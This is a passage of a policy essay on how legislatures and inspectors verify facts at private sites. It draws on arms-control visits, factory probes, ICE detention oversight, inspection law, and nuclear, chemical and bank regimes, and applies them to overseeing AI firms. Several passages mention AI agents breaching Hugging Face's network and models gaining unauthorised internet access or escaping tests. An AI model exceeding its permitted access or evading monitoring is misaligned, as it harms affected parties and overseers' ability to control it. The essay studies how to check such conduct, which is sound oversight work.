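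The group spent about four hours there and had wide but not unlimited access to the transmitting and receiving buildings. Its members took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and brought home samples of the concrete. Three days later, they said at a press conference that the radar did not violate the treaty at that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

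They had good evidence for what they saw, but some of it could not support what they inferred.

| What they saw | What they inferred | How well it followed |
|---|---|---|
| An unfinished site, at least two years from completion | The radar was not yet "deployed", so it did not violate the treaty | Poorly, because the treaty also covered radars under construction |
| Cheap materials and rough workmanship | The radar would probably never be usable in a missile defence | Only partly, because bad building work does not show what a building is for |
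| No concrete walls reinforced against a nuclear blast | The radar was not meant to direct a missile defence during an attack | Fairly well, but an early-warning radar does most of its work before the warheads land and has less need of such walls |

A visit was least useful for judging whether the radar was legal, because the administration's case rested on where the radar stood and which way it faced, and nobody had to go inside to establish either. A State Department spokesman said the visitors' findings did not change its conclusion, and warned against judging from a single visit while Moscow was seeking publicity. In December, *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (Reagan, 1987) likewise reported that the delegation's observations "in no way change the assessment" that the radar's main job was to detect and track ballistic missiles.

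In October 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher, 1989), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists this among several admissions Moscow had suddenly begun to make. Former Soviet officials later explained that the station was for early warning and that planners had put it inland because building in the far north would have cost much more.

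The administration had therefore been right about the violation and the delegation wrong. But the delegation's doubts that the radar was meant for missile defence held up better than its hosts' claim that it was for tracking satellites. Reagan's December report was more careful about the radar's purpose than his administration's public accusations. It described a radar for detection and tracking, and claimed only that any radar of this type had some potential to help manage a missile defence.

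The delegation's photographs were more useful than its verdict because other people could study them. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article published soon after the trip, noted that the buildings contained no antennas or other equipment for sending or receiving signals. Corrugated metal, which blocks radar waves, covered the receiving side. A French satellite photograph from late 1986 seemed to show a different covering there, which radar waves could pass through. Inside, someone appeared to have cut cables and removed connectors. The article raised the possibility that the Soviets, who said they were still building the station, were already taking it apart.

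Satellites could not settle that question. It became important in October, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told the American secretary of state that construction would stop for a year. Reagan objected in his report that the remaining work was indoors, so it would be difficult to tell whether the Soviets had kept their word. Visitors returning a few months later could have compared the rooms with the first set of photographs.

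### Measurements by the Natural Resources Defense Council

The delegation had taken cameras to Krasnoyarsk. On other trips the NRDC, a private group acting for neither Congress nor the administration, took scientific instruments, which let it test narrower claims. It worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose vice-president, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, advised Gorbachev and had also accompanied the congressmen around the radar.

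In May 1986 the NRDC and the Academy agreed to set up seismic stations near American and Soviet nuclear test sites. The two governments were then arguing about whether either could detect cheating on limits to underground tests. A treaty capped these explosions at 150 kilotons, and Downey led a group in the House that wanted to lower the cap to one kiloton. The Reagan administration believed several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the existing limit, but it was still conducting studies to strengthen the basis for that judgment.

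American seismologists installed seismometers at three places in Kazakhstan, within roughly 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Whether a seismometer can pick out a small explosion depends on how much the ground is already shaking and how much of the signal the rock absorbs along the way. The seismologists found very little background shaking in the area, and high-frequency waves travelled well through its hard rock. Both findings suggested that stations inside the Soviet Union could detect smaller tests than distant stations could.

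The project did not check whether the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Moscow had already suspended its tests when the stations opened, so there were no explosions to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet side had the Americans switch off their equipment during the blasts. The stations gave good evidence about how well monitoring could work, but not about the tests the administration suspected of breaking the limit.

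On 5 July 1989 an NRDC team took radiation detectors aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser off Yalta in the Black Sea. The ship carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement with the United States to limit such missiles at sea, but American officials argued that nobody could verify a limit, because a nuclear missile looks much like a conventional one. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, the KGB tried to stop the visit and Gorbachev overruled it.

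The team placed a portable germanium detector on the missile's launch tube. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which the detector separates finely enough to tell one material from another. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that they had identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. They calculated that the same equipment could probably have done so from four metres away. The measurement did not reveal the details of the warhead's design. Soviet scientists also detected neutrons from the warhead using equipment in a helicopter tens of metres away.

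The Americans brought their own detector and published how they used it, so other physicists could check the reasoning without trusting the NRDC or the Soviet navy. But they knew beforehand where the warhead was. Four metres is a short distance on a cruiser 610 feet long, and a crew that wanted to cheat could keep a warhead deep inside the ship or shield it. The experiment showed that inspectors standing next to a launcher could tell whether it held a nuclear weapon, if the host let them get that close, but not that they could find every warhead on board.

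### Who chooses what the visitors see

The investigators at Lockland knew where to look because people inside the plant had told them. According to The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Senators Called To Testify*, the officers who judged the court-martial in 1944 also visited the factory, but only the departments that witnesses had mentioned. They therefore had a particular claim to check in each one.

The Truman Committee also made visits that could hardly have uncovered anything like the falsified tests at Lockland. *Truman Committee Visits Plants Here*, a Wichita, Kansas, newspaper report, describes a "whirlwind courtesy inspection" of the Beech and Cessna aircraft factories in a single morning. The senators came by special invitation because they were running ahead of schedule. Their spokesmen warmly praised the efficiency of both plants, perhaps deservedly.

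The Truman Committee (1943) announced that two of its senators had privately interviewed about 250 witnesses after local leaders in Dallas complained that an aircraft plant there was wasting its workforce. Private interviews matter because employees may have something to lose by talking. At Wright's Lockland plant, company managers and Army supervisors had both pressured inspectors who rejected parts, and some Army officials regarded writing to an elected official as insubordination.

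Hosts can also mislead visitors just by choosing which site to show them. In July 1989 an NRDC delegation examined a laser in Soviet Kazakhstan that American officials had described as a possible weapon. The visitors concluded that it would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite in orbit. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said they had been duped into declaring a whole centre harmless after a "snapshot" of one part of it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Gaffney had a point about the rest of the complex, but he was less persuasive about the laser itself, because the visitors could assess its power and equipment elsewhere would not change it.

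The risk that hosts will mislead visitors by preparing a site therefore depends on what the visitors want to know. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the site had become a "Potemkin Village", a showpiece for guests. The Soviets could have emptied the rooms before the congressmen arrived, but they could not have moved a radar some thirty storeys high to the coast. At Lockland, the company could tidy the factory before Knudsen came, but the Army could still trace and inspect the engines it had already received.

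Visitors also do better if they wait before announcing their findings. In December 1987 the Reagan administration accepted a Soviet invitation to inspect components of two other disputed radars, near Moscow and at Gomel. Its experts photographed the equipment and took their material home to study while the State Department withheld judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The congressmen had taken only three days to announce a conclusion about Krasnoyarsk. With more time to study the treaty, they might have noticed that it also covered unfinished radars.

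Cochran told a Soviet reporter that site visits would be unnecessary if the Soviet Union published the kind of data that the United States did. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* made the related point that Soviet secrecy had allowed Americans to assume the worst. By inviting visitors, Moscow could answer those suspicions while still controlling how much it revealed.

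### The Bay Area mission, May 2026

In May 2026 three House Democrats, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area on what they called a fact-finding mission. They co-chair the House Democratic Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Innovation Economy, which cannot issue subpoenas because it is a party body rather than a House committee.

The AI commission's co-chairs visited California's Bay Area to build the commission's expertise and collect policy ideas, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026). They went to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the College of San Mateo and Stanford University, where they met the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. They also talked to scientists, students, labour experts, state officials, start-up founders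 and companies. The announcement does not name the companies or mention any system, record or claim that the visitors examined.

The co-chairs were gathering advice rather than checking a disputed fact, as the missions to Lockland and the *Slava* had done. They asked a wide range of people what was happening and what Congress should do about it. Gottheimer said the trip had given them an "unfiltered look" at breakthroughs and risks. Conversations with researchers outside the big firms may well have been franker than a company briefing, but everything the visitors heard was still someone's account.

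Advice of this kind is useful, especially to a Congress with few technical staff, and can prepare lawmakers for a later mission. The group that went to Krasnoyarsk included people who already knew enough about electronics and nuclear weapons to look for reinforced walls and take samples of the concrete. The co-chairs could not have uncovered the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents first crossed the company's internet boundary on 26 May, after the trip was over.

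Gathering evidence would be harder on a visit to an AI firm than at an engine factory. The Army board could see that Lockland was dirty and disorganised just by walking through it. An AI firm's office looks much the same whether or not its models are escaping from tests. A demonstration is not much better, because the firm chooses the model, the task and the safeguards, and can rehearse the result.

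The visitors would need to arrive with a question that the firm's records could answer. They could ask how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, which Greg Casar's exchange with the company left unanswered. They could pick several weeks from the previous year without telling OpenAI in advance which ones. The lawmakers' own technical adviser could then specify a search of the monitoring logs, watch an OpenAI engineer run it, and compare the count with what the company had told Congress. The adviser should also ask about any period with no logs, in case the monitoring had been disconnected. If the lawmakers published their search method and the totals, other experts could judge whether the search would have caught most incidents, and OpenAI could keep the logs private.

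## Inspecting private premises: legal limits and working regimes

Lawmakers who wanted to watch an engineer search OpenAI's logs would need the company's permission, because a subpoena does not authorize entry to the building. In the United States, the power to enter private premises belongs mainly to government agencies, which can use it only as far as a statute and the Fourth Amendment allow.

### Congress at the door

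In 1951 a Senate committee on organised crime spent a day questioning Charles Nelson, who controlled an illegal lottery in Washington and had no lawyer present. It then sent him home with a policeman on its staff to fetch a small red account book. The policeman instead took papers from a drawer. The committee passed them to prosecutors, and seventy of them became exhibits at Nelson's trial.

The D.C. Circuit overturned the conviction in *Nelson v. United States* (1953). It held that the Fourth Amendment binds Congress as well as the police, and that Nelson had not freely consented, because the committee had threatened him with prosecution whether he refused to answer, lied or told the truth. But the judges wrote that a court cannot order a committee to stop such a search and can only refuse to give the search legal effect in a case before it.

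A committee that wants facts for a report or a bill might lose little under that rule, but its employees risk being sued. In *Dombrowski v. Eastland* (1967), the Supreme Court let civil rights activists sue a Senate subcommittee's lawyer over his alleged part in an illegal raid, although it dismissed their claim against the subcommittee's chairman. Committee staff therefore have good reason to get a company's permission before entering its offices.

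### When an agency may enter

Norman See refused to let a Seattle fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *See v. Seattle* (1967), which extended the existing protection of homes against warrantless inspections to commercial buildings.

Eleven years later, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court considered a federal law that let workplace-safety inspectors enter businesses without a warrant. The owner of a plumbing and electrical company in Idaho had turned an inspector away. The Court sided with him and required a warrant, but made it easy to get. The agency only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable standards, such as a general plan for inspecting a trade, not that the business has probably broken the law. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner,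 so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

Inspectors can enter some businesses without a warrant because the government has regulated them so closely that their owners can expect little privacy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such trades: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running an automobile junkyard. The Court had added junkyards in *New York v. Burger* (1987), which set three conditions for these inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must make the inspections regular and predictable enough to limit the inspectors' discretion.

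*Patel* concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the requirement down because owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. An officer can instead write an administrative subpoena on the spot, and an owner who objects can ask a judge or similar official to cancel it.

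The city argued that any delay would let a hotel falsify its register. The majority replied that the police could get a warrant in advance without the owner's knowledge, or guard the register until the hearing. Police can guard a book at a reception desk, but an engineer could alter an AI firm's logs remotely. An agency that inspected AI firms would need a way to secure a copy of the logs before any dispute over access began.

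Google filed a brief supporting the hotels. The majority cited it when explaining that almost every business would count as "closely regulated" if general rules on licences, taxes and hygiene were enough. In California, AI developers now have to publish safety policies and report some incidents, but they don't face regular inspections as mines do. An AI firm could therefore argue that, under current law, it is more like a hotel than a mine.

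Congress could change that with a detailed inspection law, even though the industry is young. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of stone quarries although federal regulation of quarries was recent. The Court based its decision on how pervasive and regular the regulation was, not on how long it had existed. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new and dangerous industry that should be open to such inspections. AI firms would probably argue that their offices, unlike mines, are not intrinsically dangerous. A law that provided for warrants when a firm refuses entry would avoid most of this argument.

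### A right of entry for legislators

Members of Congress have an unusual right to enter immigration detention centres. Every year since 2020, Congress has included a condition known as Section 527 in the Department of Homeland Security's budget. The department may not use the money to keep out members who come to conduct oversight at any facility "operated by or for" it that holds immigrants. Members do not have to give notice, though the department may ask their staff for 24 hours' notice. Private prison companies run most of the centres, according to KSAT's *Democrats in Congress, able to visit ICE lockups in Texas, describe grim conditions* (2026), so the right also applies to sites run by private businesses.

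Section 527 also forbids the department from making temporary changes that alter what a visiting member sees. The American visitors to the Krasnoyarsk radar had no such protection. Members can also guard against staging by visiting repeatedly. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, has visited the family detention centre at Dilley seven times since it reopened in 2025. He met four pregnant women there who were gone by his next visit, and a two-month-old baby who had spent nearly half his life in the centre. The department says that claims of poor conditions are false, and few other outsiders can get in to check.

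In June 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs the detention system, began demanding seven days' notice from members of Congress before visits. It also said its field offices were exempt from these visits because they did not detain people. Twelve House Democrats sued in July. Judge Jia Cobb suspended both policies in December, finding that a seven-day delay "prevents" entry and that some field offices were holding people.

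On 8 January 2026, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, reissued the notice rule and told ICE to enforce it only with money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a separate law that gave the agency $45 billion for detention and did not contain Section 527. Two days later, officials used that reasoning to turn members of Congress away from a federal building near Minneapolis. Cobb temporarily blocked the rule on 2 February because the department had very probably used restricted money to write it and begin enforcing it. Noem issued an identical policy the same day, after the department's annual funding had lapsed. Cobb suspended that version too on 2 March, in *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

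The government appealed and asked to enforce the rule in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit refused in an order of 8 May 2026, *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with the refusal because the government had shown little harm beyond inconvenience. The one security incident it cited involved the mayor of Newark, who has no right of entry under Section 527, and the government had not explained how more notice would have prevented it.

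Rao nevertheless thought the members would ultimately lose because they had no right to sue. Cobb had treated entry as each member's legal right, so a member who is turned away suffers a personal injury that a court can remedy. Rao replied that a member inspecting a detention centre uses Congress's power, not a private right, and that Congress cannot give that power to individuals by statute. She also doubted that Section 527 creates a right at all, since it restricts how a department spends money and does not expressly authorise visits. The court took no position on this in its short order. *Judge Stays ICE Oversight Visit Case Pending Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reported in July that the lower court had paused the case. The appeals court scheduled argument for 3 November, and The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026), updated on 15 November, lists no ruling.

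If Rao's view prevails, the condition would stay in the budget, but individual members could not enforce it in court. They would have to persuade their chamber to sue or to use its control over the department's money.

ICE has restricted what members can do once inside. Detainees used to put their names on a sign-up sheet or talk to visitors during a tour. Under a policy of May 2026, a member must name each detainee at least two business days ahead and supply a signed consent form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats ask new ICE director to roll back policy limiting oversight visits* (2026). Members therefore cannot submit requests for detainees they don't already know of. The department has said that the policy does not stop lawmakers from speaking to detainees, and 78 House members have asked it to withdraw the policy. Detainees also have reason to be careful about talking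 to members. Lawyers for a Belizean man at the Adelanto centre in California said that officials moved him out of state and scheduled his deportation after he talked to three members.

The right to enter detention centres depends on the government's control of them. An AI firm's offices belong to the firm, so restricting a department's budget would not create a right to enter them. Congress could deny government contracts to AI firms that refuse visits, but a firm could avoid the condition by giving up the contracts.

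### Chemical plants, reactors and banks

Three established inspection regimes give inspectors much more access to private companies than a congressional visit does. Inspectors check chemical plants under an international treaty, and American agencies keep staff at nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

| | Chemical weapons inspections | Resident nuclear inspectors | Bank examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
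| Who picks the target | An international body, partly by weighted random draw | The inspectors, under a programme that ranks equipment by risk | The examiners, who choose which loans and businesses to review |
| Notice | 48 or 120 hours for most commercial plants | None for daily checks | Usually weeks, but permanent teams work at the largest banks |
| Who receives the report | The inspected country's government, in confidence | The company and the public, apart from sensitive details | The bank's directors and the regulator, in confidence |

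The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member country to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that the plants are not making weapons. They tour the production area and compare the plant's records with its declaration. They may also ask for samples, which company staff usually take while the inspectors watch. The inspectors can set their analytical equipment to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that they don't learn the recipe for a commercial product.

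The treaty also lets one country demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, declared or not. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but can then keep it out of the site for up to 108 hours. Challenge inspections use managed access, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets while still showing inspectors what they need. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

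Congress added safeguards for American companies in 1998. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant like the one in *Barlow's*. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant, which requires good reason to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. This could be hard to show within a few days if the suspicion rests on another country's secret intelligence. The president can also refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.

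Routine inspections are much better at checking what a country has declared than at finding what it has hidden. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Challenge inspections are meant to find undeclared activity, but no country has requested one.

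Inspectors are at American nuclear power plants almost every working day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually assigns at least two to each site and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't get too close to the company. The company must give them office space and the same immediate access as its own employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors visit the control room, attend meetings and read the database in which workers record faults. The company can ask the commission to keep trade secrets out of the published reports.

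Daily access for inspectors did not prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. A company report from April 2000 had included a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but the commission's inspectors had not followed it up. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for checks, but then let it keep running into February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision. The owner later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over its employees' false statements to the commission.

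Bank examiners work mostly with records, as inspectors at an AI firm would. Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They read loan files, internal audits and the bank's models of its own risks, then rate the bank from 1 to 5. Federal law keeps their reports confidential, partly because news of a poor rating could start a run. Since 2006, a bank has also been able to give its supervisor a privileged legal memo and keep the right to withhold it from anyone else. A company that volunteers such a memo to Congress has no assurance of keeping that right.

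Examiners can still miss what a bank leaves out of its regular reports. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of complex bets on corporate debt, although federal examiners worked permanently inside the bank. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had omitted the portfolio's results from its standard reports to the examiners. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, examiners had seen many of the problems. In its review of the collapse, the Federal Reserve counted 31 open warnings, about three times as many as at similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix the problems quickly enough. The public and most of Congress knew nothing of the warnings. Publishing them might have put pressure on the managers sooner, but it might also have set off a run on the bank sooner.

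### How many records to check

Inspectors cannot read everything, so they often examine a sample. Suppose that a share p of a company's records is faulty and an inspector draws n of them at random from a large collection. The chance that any one draw turns up a sound record is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

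If 7% of the records are faulty, an inspector who draws 40 at random has about a 94.5% chance of finding at least one faulty record. If only one record in a thousand is faulty, the inspector needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance. When faults are rare, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of records that are faulty.

The formula holds only if the inspector recognises every fault he sees. If he recognises only half, the chance in the first example falls to 76%. At the Lockland engine factory, where about 30% of the spare parts were outside tolerance, a random sample of ten would have included at least one bad part 97% of the time. But Army inspectors who could examine parts only by eye might still have passed it.

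The arithmetic fails if the company chooses which records the inspector can sample. Suppose it holds 10,000 records, 700 of them faulty, and removes 630 of the faulty ones before he arrives. He then draws from 9,370 records, 70 of them faulty, and 40 draws have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. If the company removes all 700, his chance is zero however many he reads. An inspector therefore needs evidence that the collection is complete, such as an unbroken series of serial numbers or a matching set of records that someone else holds.

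Random sampling is also a weak way to find events that cluster. Suppose an AI firm had serious incidents in three weeks of a year, and a committee's adviser examined five of the 52 weeks at random. The adviser would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of those three weeks, and even examining twenty weeks would raise it only to 78%. The adviser would do better to start with weeks that an employee or an outside victim had pointed to, then add some random ones to see whether the problem went further.

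### From a plant to an AI firm

A computer can search all of an AI firm's logs, so an inspector may not need to rely on a sample, but it is difficult to write a search that recognises incidents. He can test the search by reading a random sample of the logs it did not flag. If he reads 300 and finds no incidents, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged logs contain one. But 1% of ten million logs would still be 100,000, so he should also check whether the search finds incidents the firm has already admitted.

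Such a search could protect secrets in much the way the chemical inspectors' equipment does. The firm could run the inspector's search on its own computers and return only counts, dates and relevant passages, without revealing its training methods or customers' messages. Managed access as the treaty describes it would need to change, because it lets a site log off its computers. That hides little of what matters in a chemical plant, but it would hide most of the evidence at an AI firm.

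Notice would also have to be much shorter. An AI firm can delete a model or copy it to a data centre in another state within hours, whereas a company can hardly rebuild a chemical plant in 120 hours, and production may leave residues in the pipes. A search of the AI firm's headquarters would show neither the copying nor the deletion. Inspectors would need an order to preserve records before the firm learned what they wanted, and access to the systems where the models ran.

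Inspectors could also compare what goes into an AI firm with what comes out, as chemical inspectors do at a plant. Training and running large models takes a great deal of computing power, and if a firm rents it, the cloud provider will have bills and usage records. If those records showed much more computing than the firm's list of models could explain, the inspectors would have reason to ask whether a system was missing from the list. The check would work less well for a firm that owned its data centres, and a small but dangerous experiment could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones.

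Inspectors could test a model directly, but they would need to know that they had the right one. A digital fingerprint calculated from the model's file could show that they had tested the same version employees used, but not whether the firm had given it the same instructions, tools and safeguards as in ordinary use. European officials already have legal powers to evaluate some models themselves, but no American agency has a comparable right of entry.

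Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners also have detailed standards to judge a company against. AI has few agreed technical limits, so an inspector would have to start with the firm's own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An inspector could check whether a firm ran the tests its framework required, who saw the results, and whether anyone overruled a warning. The inspector could find much of this in emails, meeting notes and access records, and would not need to understand the model's internal workings for any of it.

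The resident inspector's daily contact with staff may be the most useful feature to copy, because employees know which results worried them and which systems never appeared on an official list. Embedded evaluators, outsiders whom some AI firms have agreed to admit, could have similar contact, but the firm, not a statute, would set the terms. An inspector with a legal right to see the firm's incident database and attend internal meetings would not have to rely on what managers chose to report. Employees would also need a way to speak to the inspector without their managers knowing. Under a rule like ICE's, which requires visitors to name the people they want to see two days in advance, managers would know who was talking to the inspector.

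## Investigators a legislature can create or direct

A committee that obtains an AI firm's incident logs still needs people who can interpret them, and Congress has few of its own. Congress can turn to its permanent auditors, set up a commission for a single inquiry, or rely on an independent agency that investigates accidents. A committee leader can request a study from the auditors by letter. Creating a new agency or a commission with legal powers requires a law, which the president can veto.

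| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Power over private firms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office, since 1921 | The president, with advice from a congressional panel and Senate approval | Subpoenas only for records that a law or agreement already lets it see | Usually public, though the requester can delay release by up to 30 days |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | A board of six senators and six House members | Subpoenas by majority vote of the board | Public unless secrecy laws or the board prevented it |
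| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2009–2011 | Congressional leaders of both parties | Subpoenas, with some support from each party's appointees | Public, with dissents |
| Deepwater Horizon commission, 2010–2011 | President Obama | None | Public |
| National Transportation Safety Board, since 1967 | The president, with Senate approval | Subpoenas and a right to enter accident sites | Public, with most of the evidence |

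### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) employs more than 3,000 people to check how the government spends money and runs its programmes. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. The office gives ranking members' requests the same priority as chairs' requests, so the minority can start a study the majority doesn't want.

Federal agencies must give the GAO the records it needs. If one refuses, the GAO's head, the comptroller general, can make a formal demand, which gives the agency 20 days to answer. The comptroller general must then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and can sue if the agency still withholds the records 20 days after that report. David Walker, then comptroller general, sued Vice-President Dick Cheney in 2002 to learn which outsiders had met the task force that drew up the administration's energy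 policy. A district judge dismissed the case, partly because no committee had subpoenaed the information, and Walker did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed the GAO's right to sue in 2017, but the president or his budget director can still block a suit over some sensitive records.

The GAO has much weaker rights over companies. Merck's contracts to sell medicines to federal agencies let the auditors examine records directly related to those contracts. When the auditors also sought records of Merck's research and marketing spending, the Supreme Court largely limited them to the direct costs of making the drugs, in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). An AI firm that sells chatbot subscriptions to the Pentagon could similarly argue that safety tests on an unreleased model are not directly related to its contract.

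Otherwise the office depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. When it studied how generative AI is trained in 2024, the developers it met described their training data only in general terms. Congress can widen the office's access by statute. The CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law, let the office see the relevant records of any company that received federal help and interview its employees.

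The GAO is better placed to examine the government's own dealings with AI firms. Some of its staff have security clearances, so a committee could ask them to find out whether officials followed the unpublished White House framework when reviewing a particular model, and what those officials did if a test went badly.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a technical office with a stronger power over companies. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* let the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) subpoena witnesses and documents. A subpoena needed seven of the board's twelve votes, and each party had six, so neither could issue one alone. Federal agencies also had to supply information on request. A committee chair, the board or the office's director could start a study.

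The act barred the OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities. If it were assessing an AI model today, it would probably have to hire an outside group to run the tests. Its staff, about 140 permanent employees by the end, worked mainly from research, interviews and advisory panels that included company experts.

The OTA was willing to contradict an administration. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, wrote a paper for the OTA on President Reagan's plan for space-based missile defence. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw the paper. The OTA had outside experts review the paper and stood by it.

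Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 after promising to cut spending, and the OTA, at about $22 million a year, was an easy target. Critics said it duplicated work by the GAO and universities, and its studies often arrived too late to influence a vote. Some also thought it favoured Democrats. The office closed that September. CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* reproduces the budget law that provided for the OTA's dismissed employees. Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, so a revived OTA could presumably still issue subpoenas.

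In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final budget left the money out. A study that Congress had commissioned recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service instead. The GAO had already set up a science and technology team in January 2019.

More recent proposals would create a congressional committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, and that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel in the House. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the House panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The chambers could give such a committee subpoena power without the president's signature, but it would still have to find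 technical staff.

### Commissions with and without subpoenas

Congress can also choose its own investigators for a single inquiry. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot appoint officials who enforce the law, but accepted that its appointees can investigate and report, as a committee does.

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission by law in May 2009. Democratic leaders chose six of its members and Republican leaders chose four. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reviewed millions of pages of documents. The investor Warren Buffett, whose company owned a large stake in the credit-rating firm Moody's, declined to testify about the firm. The commission subpoenaed him, and he appeared in June 2010.

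It also subpoenaed Goldman Sachs that month. The bank had answered earlier requests with about five terabytes of data, which the commission estimated at 2.5 billion pages, but had left specific questions unanswered. A firm can hide a fact by sending too much data, and a subpoena let the commission insist on particular answers.

The commissioners could still disagree about what the evidence meant. The six Democratic appointees endorsed the final report, and the four Republicans wrote two dissents.

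President Obama set up the other commission by executive order after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill. An executive order could not give the commission subpoena power. The House voted 420–1 for a bill that would have done so, but the Senate never passed it.

The companies nevertheless gave the commission a lot of evidence. Halliburton, which had cemented the well, supplied documents, along with cement ingredients similar to those it had used. Chevron's laboratory ran nine tests for the commission and could not make a stable cement from Halliburton's recipe. The documents showed that Halliburton's own tests had found similar problems before the explosion, and that it had sent one bad result to BP, which owned most of the well.

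The commission had more trouble resolving conflicting accounts of what people on the rig had said and done. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, complained that he could not question witnesses under oath. He had to rely partly on sworn testimony from a separate government inquiry that had subpoena power. Halliburton also pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying computer simulations it had run after the accident, and investigators could not recover them.

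A third body, the Chemical Safety Board, did have subpoena power and used it on Transocean, which owned the rig. Transocean refused to comply, arguing that the accident was outside the board's jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014, more than three years after Obama's commission had published its report.

The commission without subpoenas therefore finished sooner and still found important evidence. But BP, Transocean and Halliburton blamed one another, so each had a reason to reveal what the others had done wrong. An AI inquiry might lack that advantage, because when an AI system misbehaves entirely inside one firm, no other company has a copy of the records or a motive to produce them.

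### The party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets expertise from the companies it investigates without letting them write the conclusions. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). It began inside the Department of Transportation and became independent in 1975. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party.

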